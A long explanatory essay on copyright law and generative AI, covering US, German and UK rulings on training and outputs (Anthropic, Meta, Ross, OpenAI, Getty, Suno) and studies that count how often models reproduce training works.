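Under the settlement, Anthropic must destroy the pirated files but may keep the models it trained. The settlement covers the company's past conduct and leaves authors free to sue over Claude's output. It also means no appeals court will review Alsup's ruling on training.

The Anthropic settlement is a poor model for illustrators and designers. It covered 482,000 books out of seven million files, partly because it excluded books whose owners had not registered them with the Copyright Office in time. Publishers routinely register books, but few illustrators register each picture. Without timely registration, an owner cannot claim the statutory damages that made Anthropic's exposure so large.

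### Why Meta won, and the market dilution theory

Thirteen writers, including Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta over its Llama models. Meta had considered paying up to $100 million for licences but found that publishers often did not hold the rights it wanted. It downloaded the books from pirate libraries instead.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria agreed with Alsup that the purpose of training was highly transformative. He found that the nature of the books favoured the authors, but that the amount copied favoured Meta because copying whole books was reasonable for that purpose. Most of his opinion concerns market harm, which he considered the most important factor, and he criticised Alsup for dismissing it.

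Chhabria considered three possible harms. A model might reproduce the books, but tests designed to make Llama do so had produced no more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book. Researchers have since extracted far more from some models, as a section below explains. Authors might also lose fees for training licences, but he called it circular to count that loss, because a developer owes a fee only if its use is not fair. The third harm was market dilution, in which cheap new works crowd out human authors without copying from their books.

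Chhabria thought this argument could often win. He rejected the comparison with schoolchildren because one person with a model can produce countless books in very little time. He thought dilution might do little to a famous novelist whose readers look for the name, but could sharply reduce sales of ordinary romances and spy novels, or keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. He wrote that training on protected works without permission would probably be unlawful in most cases.

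Meta won because the authors barely raised dilution and offered no evidence of it, while Meta's expert found that Llama's release had no effect on the authors' sales. Chhabria wrote that the ruling showed only that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments".

Judge Chhabria was also more lenient than Alsup about downloading from pirate libraries. He treated the downloading as part of the training, and said it would have weighed more heavily if it had helped the libraries keep operating. He left for later a claim that Meta had uploaded parts of the books to others while downloading them.

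Dilution describes what many artists fear well enough, but it will be hard to prove. A romance writer whose income has fallen would have to separate the effect of AI books from changes in taste, advertising and the shop's recommendations. The writer would also have to show that the copying caused the loss, since a fully licensed model would compete just as much. The theory's legal basis is also uncertain. Earlier courts had mostly counted harm from copies of protected expression, and Law360 still described the theory as unsettled in September 2026.

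### The search tool that lost on appeal

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in each court opinion. Ross Intelligence, a startup, built a rival that answered legal questions with passages from about ten million opinions. To train it, Ross's contractors wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a question and several passages graded from great to irrelevant. They based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes. Ross closed in 2021 and blamed the cost of its lawsuit with Thomson Reuters, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

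The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, largely left the dispute to a jury in 2023. He changed his mind in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) and rejected Ross's fair use defence for 2,243 headnotes. The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld that ruling on 29 September 2026, becoming the first American appeal court to rule on training an AI system. But Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Ross's system was not generative.

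Ross argued that it had used the headnotes only in training and never showed them to customers, but the court looked at the purpose of the training. Westlaw used the headnotes to help lawyers find relevant law, and Ross ultimately did the same, so its use was "minimally transformative, at best", a phrase quoted in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026). Ross could have written its questions from the opinions themselves, which nobody owns. It chose the headnotes because they were quicker, and the court held that ease does not justify copying.

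The largely factual nature of the headnotes slightly favoured Ross. Ross had taken well under 0.1 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the court regarded each one as a complete work and found that Ross had taken more than it needed. The court readily found market harm, because Ross had advertised itself against Westlaw and some law firms had switched.

| Factor | Anthropic, training | Anthropic, pirated library | Meta, training | Ross, training a search tool |
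|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | For the company | Against | For | Against |
| Nature of the works | Against | Against | Against | Slightly for |
| Amount copied | For | Against | For | Against |
| Market harm | For | Against | For, on the evidence | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Not fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

Commentators dispute how far the appeal ruling reaches. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, a group of rights holders. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (Authors Alliance, 2026) criticises the court for getting merger wrong. That criticism has some merit, since there are only so many ways to state a rule of law in a sentence. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (Sag, 2025) objects that Bibas wrongly put market harm above the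 other factors in the trial ruling, but concedes that the finding of harm might be reasonable because Ross set out to replace Westlaw.

Reading the Third Circuit's Ross decision as a ruling on ChatGPT would be a stretch. Its method, which asks what the finished product is for, is more useful to artists than its result. Alsup described the purpose of copying as teaching a model to write. If he had used the Third Circuit's method, he might have found that some of Claude's uses overlapped with those of the books. Lawyers expected parties in other AI cases to test the reasoning almost at once, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The decision binds trial judges in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but not in California or New York. Ross ordinarily has until late December to ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

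### The Copyright Office and the New York case

In May 2025, six weeks before the San Francisco rulings, the U.S. Copyright Office released a pre-publication version of its report on training. The Office declined to call training fair or unfair in general. It thought that training a model for research, or for a use that does not compete with the originals, would often be fair. But it also thought that a company that copies vast numbers of works, especially from pirate sources, to produce competing expression "goes beyond established fair use boundaries".

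The Office also rejected the comparison with human learning, because people remember what they read imperfectly and no student writes as fast as a model. It accepted dilution as a form of harm while admitting that this was "uncharted territory". Chhabria took much the same position. The report does not bind any court, and the Justice Department has since taken the other side, telling the judge in the New York litigation that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

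That litigation combines a dozen or so lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those of the Authors Guild and *The New York Times*. In September 2026 the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide fair use without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that publishers are asserting rights in 10.8 million works. No ruling had appeared by early December 2026.

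Other creative industries have also taken sides in the case. Hendrix lists the record companies' association, the music publishers, and the actors' and screenwriters' unions as supporting the authors and newspapers, and Midjourney and the video company Runway as supporting OpenAI. Authors Alliance also supports OpenAI, so writers are on both sides.

The developers say their models learn from works without reproducing them. Microsoft has made the same fair use argument about the model behind its Copilot assistant, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*. The developers have a strong precedent in a 2015 ruling by the federal appeal court in New York, which let Google scan millions of books for a search engine that showed readers only snippets. Several of the outside briefs also attack market dilution, according to Rijo. The best objection to market dilution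 builds on Alsup's. If an author cannot stop a new book that copies nothing, it would be odd if losing sales to that book could make an earlier act of copying unlawful. A licence requirement could also limit training to the few companies that can afford licences.

The news publishers respond that training on articles, and fetching them to answer questions, serves the articles' original purpose of bringing people the news. In their October brief, described in PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), they say the defendants' own experts admitted that the models did not need news articles to generalise. This resembles the point about ease that defeated Ross. The Copyright Alliance argues in its brief that even a transformative purpose would not settle the matter, that knowingly using pirated copies should weigh heavily against a developer,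 and that a working market for licences already exists.

The publishers' case seems strong on fetched articles and weaker on training alone. A chatbot that retrieves a new story and rewords it can easily replace a visit to the newspaper's site, but it is harder to describe a model that learned grammar and general knowledge from millions of old articles as a substitute for any of them.

### Pictures, music and interfaces

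Dilution should be easier to prove for illustration than for novels. Readers usually want a particular author's book, but a magazine that needs a picture of a tired commuter may accept any competent one, so a generated picture can replace the commission. The same is true of stock photographs and background music for videos.

The Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Warhol v. Goldsmith* strengthens the artists' argument. Andy Warhol had based a silkscreen of Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation licensed the silkscreen to a magazine for an issue about Prince. The Court held that this use had substantially the same purpose as the photograph, which magazines also licensed for stories about Prince, and that a new style or meaning was not enough by itself. The same objection could be raised against a generated portrait sold to a magazine. Midjourney would answer that the dispute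 concerns the copies made earlier for training, which nobody sold to magazines. A judge who follows the Third Circuit may find that answer less persuasive than Alsup would.

Licences for training also exist. The Copyright Alliance's examples include agreements between the major record labels and the AI music company Klay, and between Stability AI and both Universal Music and Warner Music. It also cites a deal between the picture agency Getty Images and the search company Perplexity, but that deal covers showing pictures in answers, so it is little evidence of the price of training on them. Adobe has trained its image generator largely on its own stock library, which suggests that a developer can build a commercial product with permission.

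The judges in California gave such deals no weight, but Stein has to follow a 1994 precedent from the appeal court in New York. That court ruled against Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles, partly because publishers already had a workable system for selling permission to copy. It counted only licensing markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop, to avoid the circularity that troubled Chhabria. Each new deal in music makes it harder to argue that no such market exists, though illustrators who work alone have fewer deals to cite.

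The biggest difference between the cases is whether outputs resemble particular works. Alsup and Chhabria both relied on the absence of copied text in what users received. The studios have pages of outputs showing their characters, and a judge who accepts that evidence could find against Midjourney on market harm without considering dilution. The artists suing Stability AI have much less evidence of this kind, and may need Chhabria's dilution theory more.

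Interface designers probably have the weakest case against training. Much of a screen is functional, so the fair use factor on the nature of the work favours the developer. A model can also learn where a menu belongs without taking anything that copyright protects. A design company could still object that a generator sells the company's customers a substitute for its templates. Its case would be stronger if the developer, like Ross, had copied one supplier's paid library to build a direct competitor.

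### ChatGPT's summary of *A Game of Thrones*

A summary can copy a book's protected expression without repeating any of its sentences. George R. R. Martin and the other authors suing OpenAI complained about what ChatGPT writes as well as how OpenAI trained it. One of their examples was a ChatGPT summary, under 600 words long, of Martin's fantasy novel *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI asked Stein to dismiss the claim about outputs, and he refused on 27 October 2025.

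Stein used the New York courts' version of filtration, in which a "more discerning" observer compares only the protected parts. He thought such an observer could easily find the summary substantially similar, because it conveyed the novel's feel by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes". He also took the setting into account. He did not decide whether the summary infringed or whether fair use would excuse it.

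How much detail a summary gives matters more than its length. "Noble families fight over a throne while something worse gathers in the north" describes an idea that fits dozens of fantasy novels. Adding that a northern lord goes to court to serve an old friend, and dies after learning who fathered the king's children, gets closer to Martin's story, though a judge might still call it a general plot. A summary that names the characters, explains how they are related, and follows them through Martin's incidents in Martin's order copies what he invented. Paraphrasing preserves the selection and sequence of incidents, which make up most of a plot.

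Stein had precedents for this. In 1993 the New York appeal court ruled against the publisher of a guide to the TV series *Twin Peaks* that retold the episodes in detail. Five years later it ruled against the publisher of a book of trivia questions about *Seinfeld*. The publisher argued that it had copied only facts, but the court held that facts about an invented world are the writers' creation. By that reasoning, a boy's fall from a tower in *A Game of Thrones* is Martin's creation.

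That answers the objection about facts for novels, but the objection about ideas is stronger. Compressing a book of nearly 300,000 words into one page removes the dialogue, the description and almost every scene, and what is left may be mostly the basic outline, which other writers are free to use. Matthew Sag warned that Stein's reasoning could also apply to Wikipedia, which has plot summaries of thousands of novels, some of them longer than ChatGPT's. Reviewers, teachers and students often write similar summaries.

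Many of those people would have a good fair use defence, and OpenAI may have one too, because hardly anyone who wants to read *A Game of Thrones* will accept a one-page summary instead. The *Twin Peaks* guide was a book detailed enough to replace episodes that a viewer had missed. ChatGPT could produce something like it if a user asked for a summary of every chapter in turn, and OpenAI's defence would then be much weaker.

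News is the reverse case, because a short summary can replace an article but copyright doesn't protect the facts in it. In April 2025 Stein had dismissed a claim over bullet-point summaries of articles from the Center for Investigative Reporting, because the summaries differed too much from the originals in style, length and structure. That November another New York judge, Colleen McMahon, let publishers continue their suit against the AI company Cohere over summaries that followed their articles more closely. A chatbot that reports what happened is fairly safe unless it keeps the reporter's structure, emphasis and phrasing.

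The *Game of Thrones* ruling matters to illustrators because a novel's plot and characters can be copied in another medium. If someone pastes a novel into an image generator and asks for a forty-page comic, the result could infringe the novelist's copyright even if the pictures resemble no earlier drawing. A court would look at the incidents and characters before it looked at the drawing.

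## Rulings on song lyrics and photographs, and whether a model is itself a copy

OpenAI can defend ChatGPT's summary of *A Game of Thrones* as a list of ideas, but that defence is not available when a chatbot recites a chorus, because it has repeated the songwriter's own words. In November 2025 two European courts also considered whether a model is itself a copy of the works it learned from, even before anyone types a prompt. The English High Court ruled on 4 November, in a case about photographs, that it was not, and a week later the Regional Court in Munich ruled that it was, in a case about lyrics. The artists suing Stability AI also claim that Stable Diffusion itself contains compressed copies of their pictures, but no American judge is known to have decided that claim on evidence.

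### Nine German songs in ChatGPT

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs. They included "Männer" and "Bochum" by Herbert Grönemeyer, "Über den Wolken" by Reinhard Mey, "Atemlos" by Kristina Bach and three children's songs by Rolf Zuckowski. According to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), nobody disputed that GPT-4 and GPT-4o were trained on all nine lyrics.

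GEMA's lawyers got the lyrics by asking ChatGPT, in German, "What are the lyrics of" followed by the song's title, then asking who wrote the song and what the chorus and verses were. ChatGPT answered without searching the web. It changed some words in every song, but the judges found the originals clearly recognisable.

OpenAI objected that the lawyers had provoked these answers, partly by telling some versions of the chatbot that they were experts who knew every lyric. It offered a quiz of thirteen questions to show how far a user can steer a model. Put together, the quiz's answers made lines from the choruses of "Atemlos" and "36 Grad". One question asked for six times six, and another for the surname of Manuel Neuer, Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup, because *neuer* also means "new". The judges thought the quiz helped GEMA, whose lawyers had done nothing like it.

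The judges first had to decide whether the lyrics were in the model. They accepted research showing that models can memorise training text, and held that a match between the training data and the model's answer to a simple prompt proves memorisation if the passage is long enough. They found the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

The judges next asked whether memorised lyrics are legally a copy. German courts treat any physical fixing of a work as a copy if people can perceive the work from it, directly or with a device. OpenAI argued that its model held only the relationships between words that it had learned from all its training data. The judges replied that this description did not matter if the model could produce the lyrics, with a chatbot and a screen serving as the device. An MP3 file is a copy even though it discards much of the recording, and so is a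 JPEG file that scatters the picture's data throughout the file. GEMA therefore did not have to show where in the weights "Männer" was.

OpenAI also relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them by computer unless the owner has opted out. The judges accepted that the exception covers copies made while preparing AI training data, because those copies serve only to extract information. They held that it does not cover lyrics that remain in the model after training, because these serve no further analysis.

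The judges did not hold that training on songs is unlawful in itself, and GEMA had not challenged the copies OpenAI made while preparing its data. But the judges added that if developers cannot prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works. That remark could apply far more widely, because OpenAI had told them that it could not completely stop its models from generating training text. Wyczik (2025), in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the court mistook training for copying. This is a good objection to the remark, which would make a whole training run unlawful because of a side effect on some of the works. It is less convincing about the nine songs, which ChatGPT reproduced on request.

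The court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) explains that OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the model and run the service, so responsibility did not shift to a user who asked a simple question. It might shift to a user who provokes the model into producing a copy.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in its models and in ChatGPT's answers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. OpenAI must tell GEMA how much it used the lyrics and what it earned from them, and it owes damages that the court has yet to calculate. The only sum awarded so far is €4,620.70 towards GEMA's legal fees, plus interest. The court found OpenAI negligent and refused it a six-month grace period, according to Thyagarajan in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright*. GEMA lost one claim, which concerned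 ChatGPT attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters.

OpenAI's appeal to the Higher Regional Court in Munich was still pending at the end of July 2026, and no ruling had appeared by early December.

### Getty's photographs and Stable Diffusion

Getty Images, the picture agency, accused Stability AI of training Stable Diffusion on its photographs without permission, but dropped most of its copyright case before Justice Joanna Smith gave judgment. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v Stability AI Ltd* reports that Getty abandoned its claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the UK. SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* reports that Getty also gave up its claim about outputs, as Stability had blocked the prompts Getty complained about. Getty's claim over its database rights ended along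 with these two. Smith therefore did not decide whether training on Getty's pictures was lawful, or whether any output copied one.

Getty's remaining claim was for secondary infringement, which in British law means dealing in infringing copies and differs from the American secondary liability at issue in the Midjourney case. A business must not import, possess or sell an article that it has reason to believe is an infringing copy. An imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed. Getty argued that Stability AI had imported Stable Diffusion into Britain and distributed it there, and that training the model in Britain would have infringed (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

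Smith agreed with Getty that an article need not be a physical object, so a downloadable file can be one. But she held that an infringing copy must itself be a copy. In an earlier case about Sony's PlayStation, a memory chip had been an infringing copy only while it contained the copied data. Getty argued that it was enough that Stability had copied the photographs while making the model. Smith disagreed because the finished weights stored none of them. She called Getty's central argument "entirely misconceived" (quoted in Wiggin, 2025).

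The expert evidence supported that conclusion. The training collection was about 220 terabytes and the weights were 3.44 gigabytes, roughly 64,000 times smaller, so the weights could not hold every picture. Smith accepted that a model can memorise an image that recurs often enough in its training data, but Getty had not shown that this model had memorised any of the photographs in the case.

Preview pictures on a stock-photo site such as Getty's carry the same watermark, so training on them exposes a model to the mark far more often than to any one photograph. Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case* (2025) reports that Smith found watermarks identical to those of iStock, a Getty company, in some generated pictures, and one infringing copy of Getty's own watermark. This infringed Getty's trade marks, but only in a few pictures from early versions of the model. A trade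 mark owner must prove that a business used the mark, or one like it, in a way the law forbids, but need not prove that anyone copied a photograph. A designer who sees a faint watermark in a generated picture should discard the picture, though the mark does not prove that the rest copies a particular photograph.

Getty took its copyright claim to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, and no ruling had appeared by early December. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* stresses that even a win for Getty would leave some questions open. For instance, the appeal judges cannot settle whether training in Britain is lawful, because Getty dropped that claim.

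### Why the two courts disagreed

Taylor Wessing considers the two courts' approaches comparable and attributes the different results mainly to the evidence. That seems largely right. If Getty had typed in a caption and got back one of its own photographs, Smith would have had evidence that the weights stored the photograph, and British law counts electronic storage in any medium as copying. The Munich judges would have had no copy to rule on if ChatGPT could only have described what "Männer" is about.

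The kind of work also mattered. Popular lyrics appear word for word on many websites, which makes a model more likely to memorise them, and GEMA had picked some of the best-known songs in Germany. Most stock photographs appear in far fewer places.

The judges disagreed about what counts as storing a work. Smith asked whether the weights had ever contained a copy, and described them as "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training. The Munich judges thought it didn't matter whether this was described as learning patterns or as storage, as long as the model could reproduce the lyrics. Their approach seems more sensible for a work that a model reproduces on request, since a zip file also contains a document despite looking nothing like it.

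The Munich test is weak because it leaves unclear how hard the text can be to extract and still count as a copy. The judges treated output from simple prompts as evidence of memorisation but did not require it. In their view, a model can contain a copy that only an expert with full access to the weights could extract. A copyright owner could therefore win a case over a copy that no ordinary user would ever see.

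The location of the copying also mattered. OpenAI ran its models on servers in several European countries, including Germany, so GEMA could sue over copies made there. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the court's order covers storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. Getty had to rely on import law because the training happened outside Britain. TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI* calls the result ironic. Britain's exception for data mining is much narrower than the EU's, which on paper gives owners more protection. But it also gives developers a reason to train abroad, and owners cannot then sue them in Britain for the training.

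### What follows from each answer

If a model is a copy, people other than its developer may infringe, and they may do so without generating anything.

| Situation | If the weights contain a copy | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trained the model abroad | The owner may be able to sue wherever the model runs or people download it | The owner has to sue over the training, usually under the law of the country where it took place, or over outputs |
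| A filter stops the model from showing the work | The copy is still in the weights | The owner may have little left to complain of, apart from the training |
| No user ever asks for the work | The model can infringe anyway | No output infringes |
| A website hosts the model for others to download | The site distributes a copy | The site distributes software |
| The owner wins | The court can order the company to stop using the model | The court can order it to stop the outputs |

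The risk is greatest for models like Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download, unlike ChatGPT's. On the Munich court's view, a designer who runs an open model on a laptop would have a copy of whatever the model memorised, though a copyright owner would have little reason to sue over that alone.

The order against OpenAI could be hard to obey. OpenAI told the court that nobody yet knows how to remove a particular text from a trained model, so a company might have to retrain the model or withdraw it. GPT-4 had already been removed from the German version of ChatGPT in April 2025. But the order covers only nine lyrics, and a model that has memorised one song is not necessarily a copy of every song in its training data.

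An American developer could also rely on Judge Alsup's ruling to argue that a copy in the weights is fair use. So the artists suing Stability could prove that the model contains their pictures and still lose on fair use.

The EU's Court of Justice may soon give national courts more guidance in case C-250/25, in which a Hungarian news publisher is suing Google over answers from its Gemini chatbot. An adviser to the court has suggested that Google could be liable for answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The judges do not have to follow such opinions, though they often do.

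On 31 July 2026 the same chamber of the Munich court took another approach to training abroad, ruling for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose service generates songs. It forbade Suno to copy GEMA's music in the United States for model training without consent (LG München I, 2026). Under EU rules, courts apply the law of the country for which the owner seeks protection, so copying in America would normally fall under American law, including fair use. The case concerned six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Mambo No. 5", and Suno admitted using "Forever Young" during development, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the music site laut.de. Suno disagreed with the ruling, which was not final, and was considering its options, as Schwarzkopp (2026) reports in *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*.

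### Concord v. Anthropic

The American case closest to GEMA's began in October 2023, when music publishers including Concord, Universal and ABKCO sued Anthropic over the lyrics of about 500 songs. They alleged that its chatbot, Claude, gave nearly complete lyrics to songs such as Katy Perry's "Roar" when asked for them, and that it copied from Don McLean's "American Pie" when asked to write a song about the death of Buddy Holly. The second example resembles Midjourney's response to "animated toys", because the user described a subject without naming a work.

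In January 2025 Judge Eumi Lee approved an agreement that settled part of the dispute. Anthropic promised to maintain the measures that stop Claude from reproducing lyrics, known as guardrails, and to apply them to new models. It also agreed to investigate any failures the publishers reported. The agreement did not cover training. In March 2025 Lee refused to stop Anthropic from training on the lyrics while the case continued, because the publishers had not shown that they would suffer irreparable harm. Guardrails limit future outputs, but they would not rebut a claim that the model's weights contain the lyrics.

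Both sides have asked Lee to decide the main issues without a trial. In a March 2026 motion, the publishers argued that Anthropic infringed 499 songs in training on the lyrics and in Claude's answers, and that neither was fair use (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic replied that it had trained on the lyrics as part of a far larger body of copyrighted material, that this was fair use, and that it is users who cause Claude to produce any lyrics (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026).

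PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) describes an August brief in which the publishers used Anthropic's argument against it. They argued that if Anthropic had no particular need for their lyrics, it could not justify copying them, and that Claude's recitals showed why it had copied them. The Third Circuit's Ross ruling, which held that convenience does not justify copying, gives some support to the point about need. But a developer can do without almost any single work in its training data, so if that defeated fair use, hardly any copyright owner would lose.

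The Munich court rejected Anthropic's argument about users when OpenAI made it. The argument may do better in the United States, though the publishers can respond, as the studios suing Midjourney have, that the company's model supplied the content.

At a hearing on 21 October 2026, Lee seemed open to the defence that training was fair use, and said that "mash-up" lyrics produced by AI might be fair use too, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a second hearing, on 30 October, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

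The fair use answer could differ for each category. A full set of lyrics replaces a visit to a website that pays publishers to show them, so fair use would be hard to argue. A new song that borrows a line or two does much less harm, and an essay that quotes a line to discuss it is a traditional example of fair use. No decision had appeared by early December.

On 4 November a California judge dismissed another suit's claims that Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, infringed the lyrics of more than 20,000 songs. The publishers may amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. In the 499-song case, their claim about missing copyright information has become harder to win since the GitHub ruling.

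### Why words are easier to compare than tunes

Lyrics are about the easiest kind of work to compare with an output. If a song contained the invented line "I kept your umbrella through eleven dry Junes" and a chatbot wrote "I've kept your umbrella for eleven dry Junes", software could line up the two and mark the changes, and few people would believe that two songwriters had thought of it independently. Filtration removes stock phrases such as "baby, don't go", but it leaves most of a good verse. The parts of a picture have no fixed order like the words of a lyric, so a court must first decide what to compare.

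Lyrics are also short, so a short output can reproduce a large share of the work. In the Meta case, Judge Chhabria thought fifty words of a book were too few to matter, but fifty words of a song could be a whole chorus.

Melody is harder to compare, partly because moving a tune into another key changes every note, yet most listeners would still hear the same tune. For example, G A B D B A G becomes D E F♯ A F♯ E D. Software can allow for this by comparing the steps between notes, but it will then find the same pattern in many folk songs, because there are only so many ways to arrange a short, singable phrase.

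Courts have therefore refused to protect some recognisable musical material. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that a repeating eight-note figure that a rapper accused Katy Perry of copying in "Dark Horse" was made of ordinary elements. In 2024 the appeal court in New York rejected a claim that Ed Sheeran's "Thinking Out Loud" copied the chords and rhythm of Marvin Gaye's "Let's Get It On". But in 2018 the Ninth Circuit upheld a verdict that "Blurred Lines" infringed another Gaye song, although many musicians thought the two songs mainly shared a feel. An AI song that merely sounds like Gaye raises the same dispute about style as a picture in the manner of Rutkowski.

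A recorded song has two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recording. In American law, the owner of a recording can stop people from copying its actual sounds, but not from making a new recording that imitates them. So a record company that finds an AI song with a voice and band much like its own artist's may have no claim over the output, unless it also owns the composition and the tune or words match. Its stronger claim is that the developer copied its recordings to train the model.

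The major labels sued the song generators Suno and Udio on that theory in 2024, and some have since settled and licensed their music. Universal and Sony are the two majors without a Suno deal, according to Schwarzkopp. On 18 September 2026 they sued Suno again, over 60,202 more recordings (PayAuthors, 2026, *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno*). They argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train its new v6 models on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). Owners of rights in Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music then sued Suno too, according to a November report (Chen, 2026, *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement*). Sony's cases against Suno and Udio were still open in June, when Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) reported that a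 fair use ruling was expected that summer, but none had appeared by early December. The American musicians' union has sued Warner and Universal over the money from their settlements.

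## Experiments that count how often models reproduce training works

The nine songs in the Munich case and the pictures of Yoda in the studios' complaints show that models can reproduce works, but not how often they do. Researchers have tried to measure this since 2021, and their results range from one suggestion in 11,000 to more than half of all attempts. Some of that variation comes from differences between the models, but much of it comes from what the researchers asked for and what they counted as a copy.

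### Copilot's 41 recitations

GitHub (2021) made an early count while Copilot was still in development. An engineer examined the 453,780 suggestions for Python code that the tool gave nearly 300 employees in their daily work. Software flagged the 473 suggestions that shared a run of at least 60 "words" with the training code. That is about six lines, because brackets and punctuation marks counted as words.

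The engineer sorted the matches by hand. Removing near-repeats of the same suggestion left 185, of which 144 were repetitive filler, standard lists such as the prime numbers, or the usual way to do a common task. The other 41 were "recitations", code specific enough to have a source, which works out to one suggestion in about 11,000, or one for every ten weeks that a developer used the tool. The sorting was a rough form of filtration because it set aside code that programmers had little freedom to write differently, and it removed 78% of the 185 matches. Most later counts of text and pictures skip this step.

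All 41 recited passages appeared in at least ten public files, and 35 of them appeared in more than a hundred. Copilot once began an empty file with the GNU General Public License, which had appeared about 700,000 times in its training data. GitHub (2023) later reported that under 1% of suggestions matched public code. That could be a hundred times the earlier rate, presumably because it includes the routine matches that the engineer had excluded. GitHub almost never found matches inside existing applications and found far more in empty or nearly empty files. A student who starts a new script every day is therefore likely to see more matches than a programmer working on a large existing product.

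### Two counts of the same image model

Two teams tested version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion and got very different rates. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) took the 350,000 pictures that recurred most often in the training data and generated 500 images from each picture's caption, 175 million in total. They then looked for captions that returned nearly the same image at least ten times, and compared those images with the training pictures. They found 94 copies by measuring the difference between pixels and 13 more by eye. The paper gives the total as 109, but the two figures add up to 107. Using 107, about one caption in 3,300 produced a copy.

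For *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022), Gowthami Somepalli and colleagues generated images from 9,000 captions picked at random from a set of 12 million training pictures, then searched the set for matches. About 170 of the generated images, or 1.9%, scored above 0.5 on a scale built to detect copies.

Random captions gave a rate about 60 times higher than captions chosen because their pictures were heavily duplicated. The two rates measured different things, so the gap is not evidence against both teams' belief that duplication promotes copying. Nasr and colleagues counted only near-identical pictures that the model produced repeatedly. The other team counted an image once, even if only the background or a piece of furniture matched. The phrase "Canvas Wall Art Print", for instance, brought back one particular sofa about 20% of the time, whatever picture hung above it. None of the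 9,000 images matched the picture whose caption had produced it.

Each count could also have missed copies. The 12 million pictures were a small part of the more than two billion available for training, so any copies of the others went unnoticed. Nasr and colleagues tried captions for only about 0.2% of the 160 million pictures they treated as the training set, and they would have overlooked a picture that the model reproduced in five of 500 attempts. It would be a mistake to apply their rate to the whole set, which would give about 49,000 memorised pictures, because they started with the pictures most likely to be memorised. When they tried the 10,000 most unusual pictures instead, they found no copies.

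The same problem affects comparisons between models. Nasr and colleagues recovered 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated pictures from Google's Imagen, or 2.3%, and called this significantly higher than Stable Diffusion's rate. But they had tested Stable Diffusion on 350,000 captions. If all 107 of its copies had come from its own 1,000 most duplicated pictures, its rate there would have been 10.7%. The results for unusual pictures are better evidence that Imagen memorised more, since it reproduced three of 500.

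Later work on images has mostly refined the idea of a copy. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) described "template" copies, in which most of a training picture returns intact and one part changes. It also found copied training images in newer systems, including Midjourney's version 4. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) is closer to a designer's daily work than the other studies. It showed that Stable Diffusion 1.4 also reproduces templates from naturally worded prompts, and traced several of the pictures to product listings on websites.

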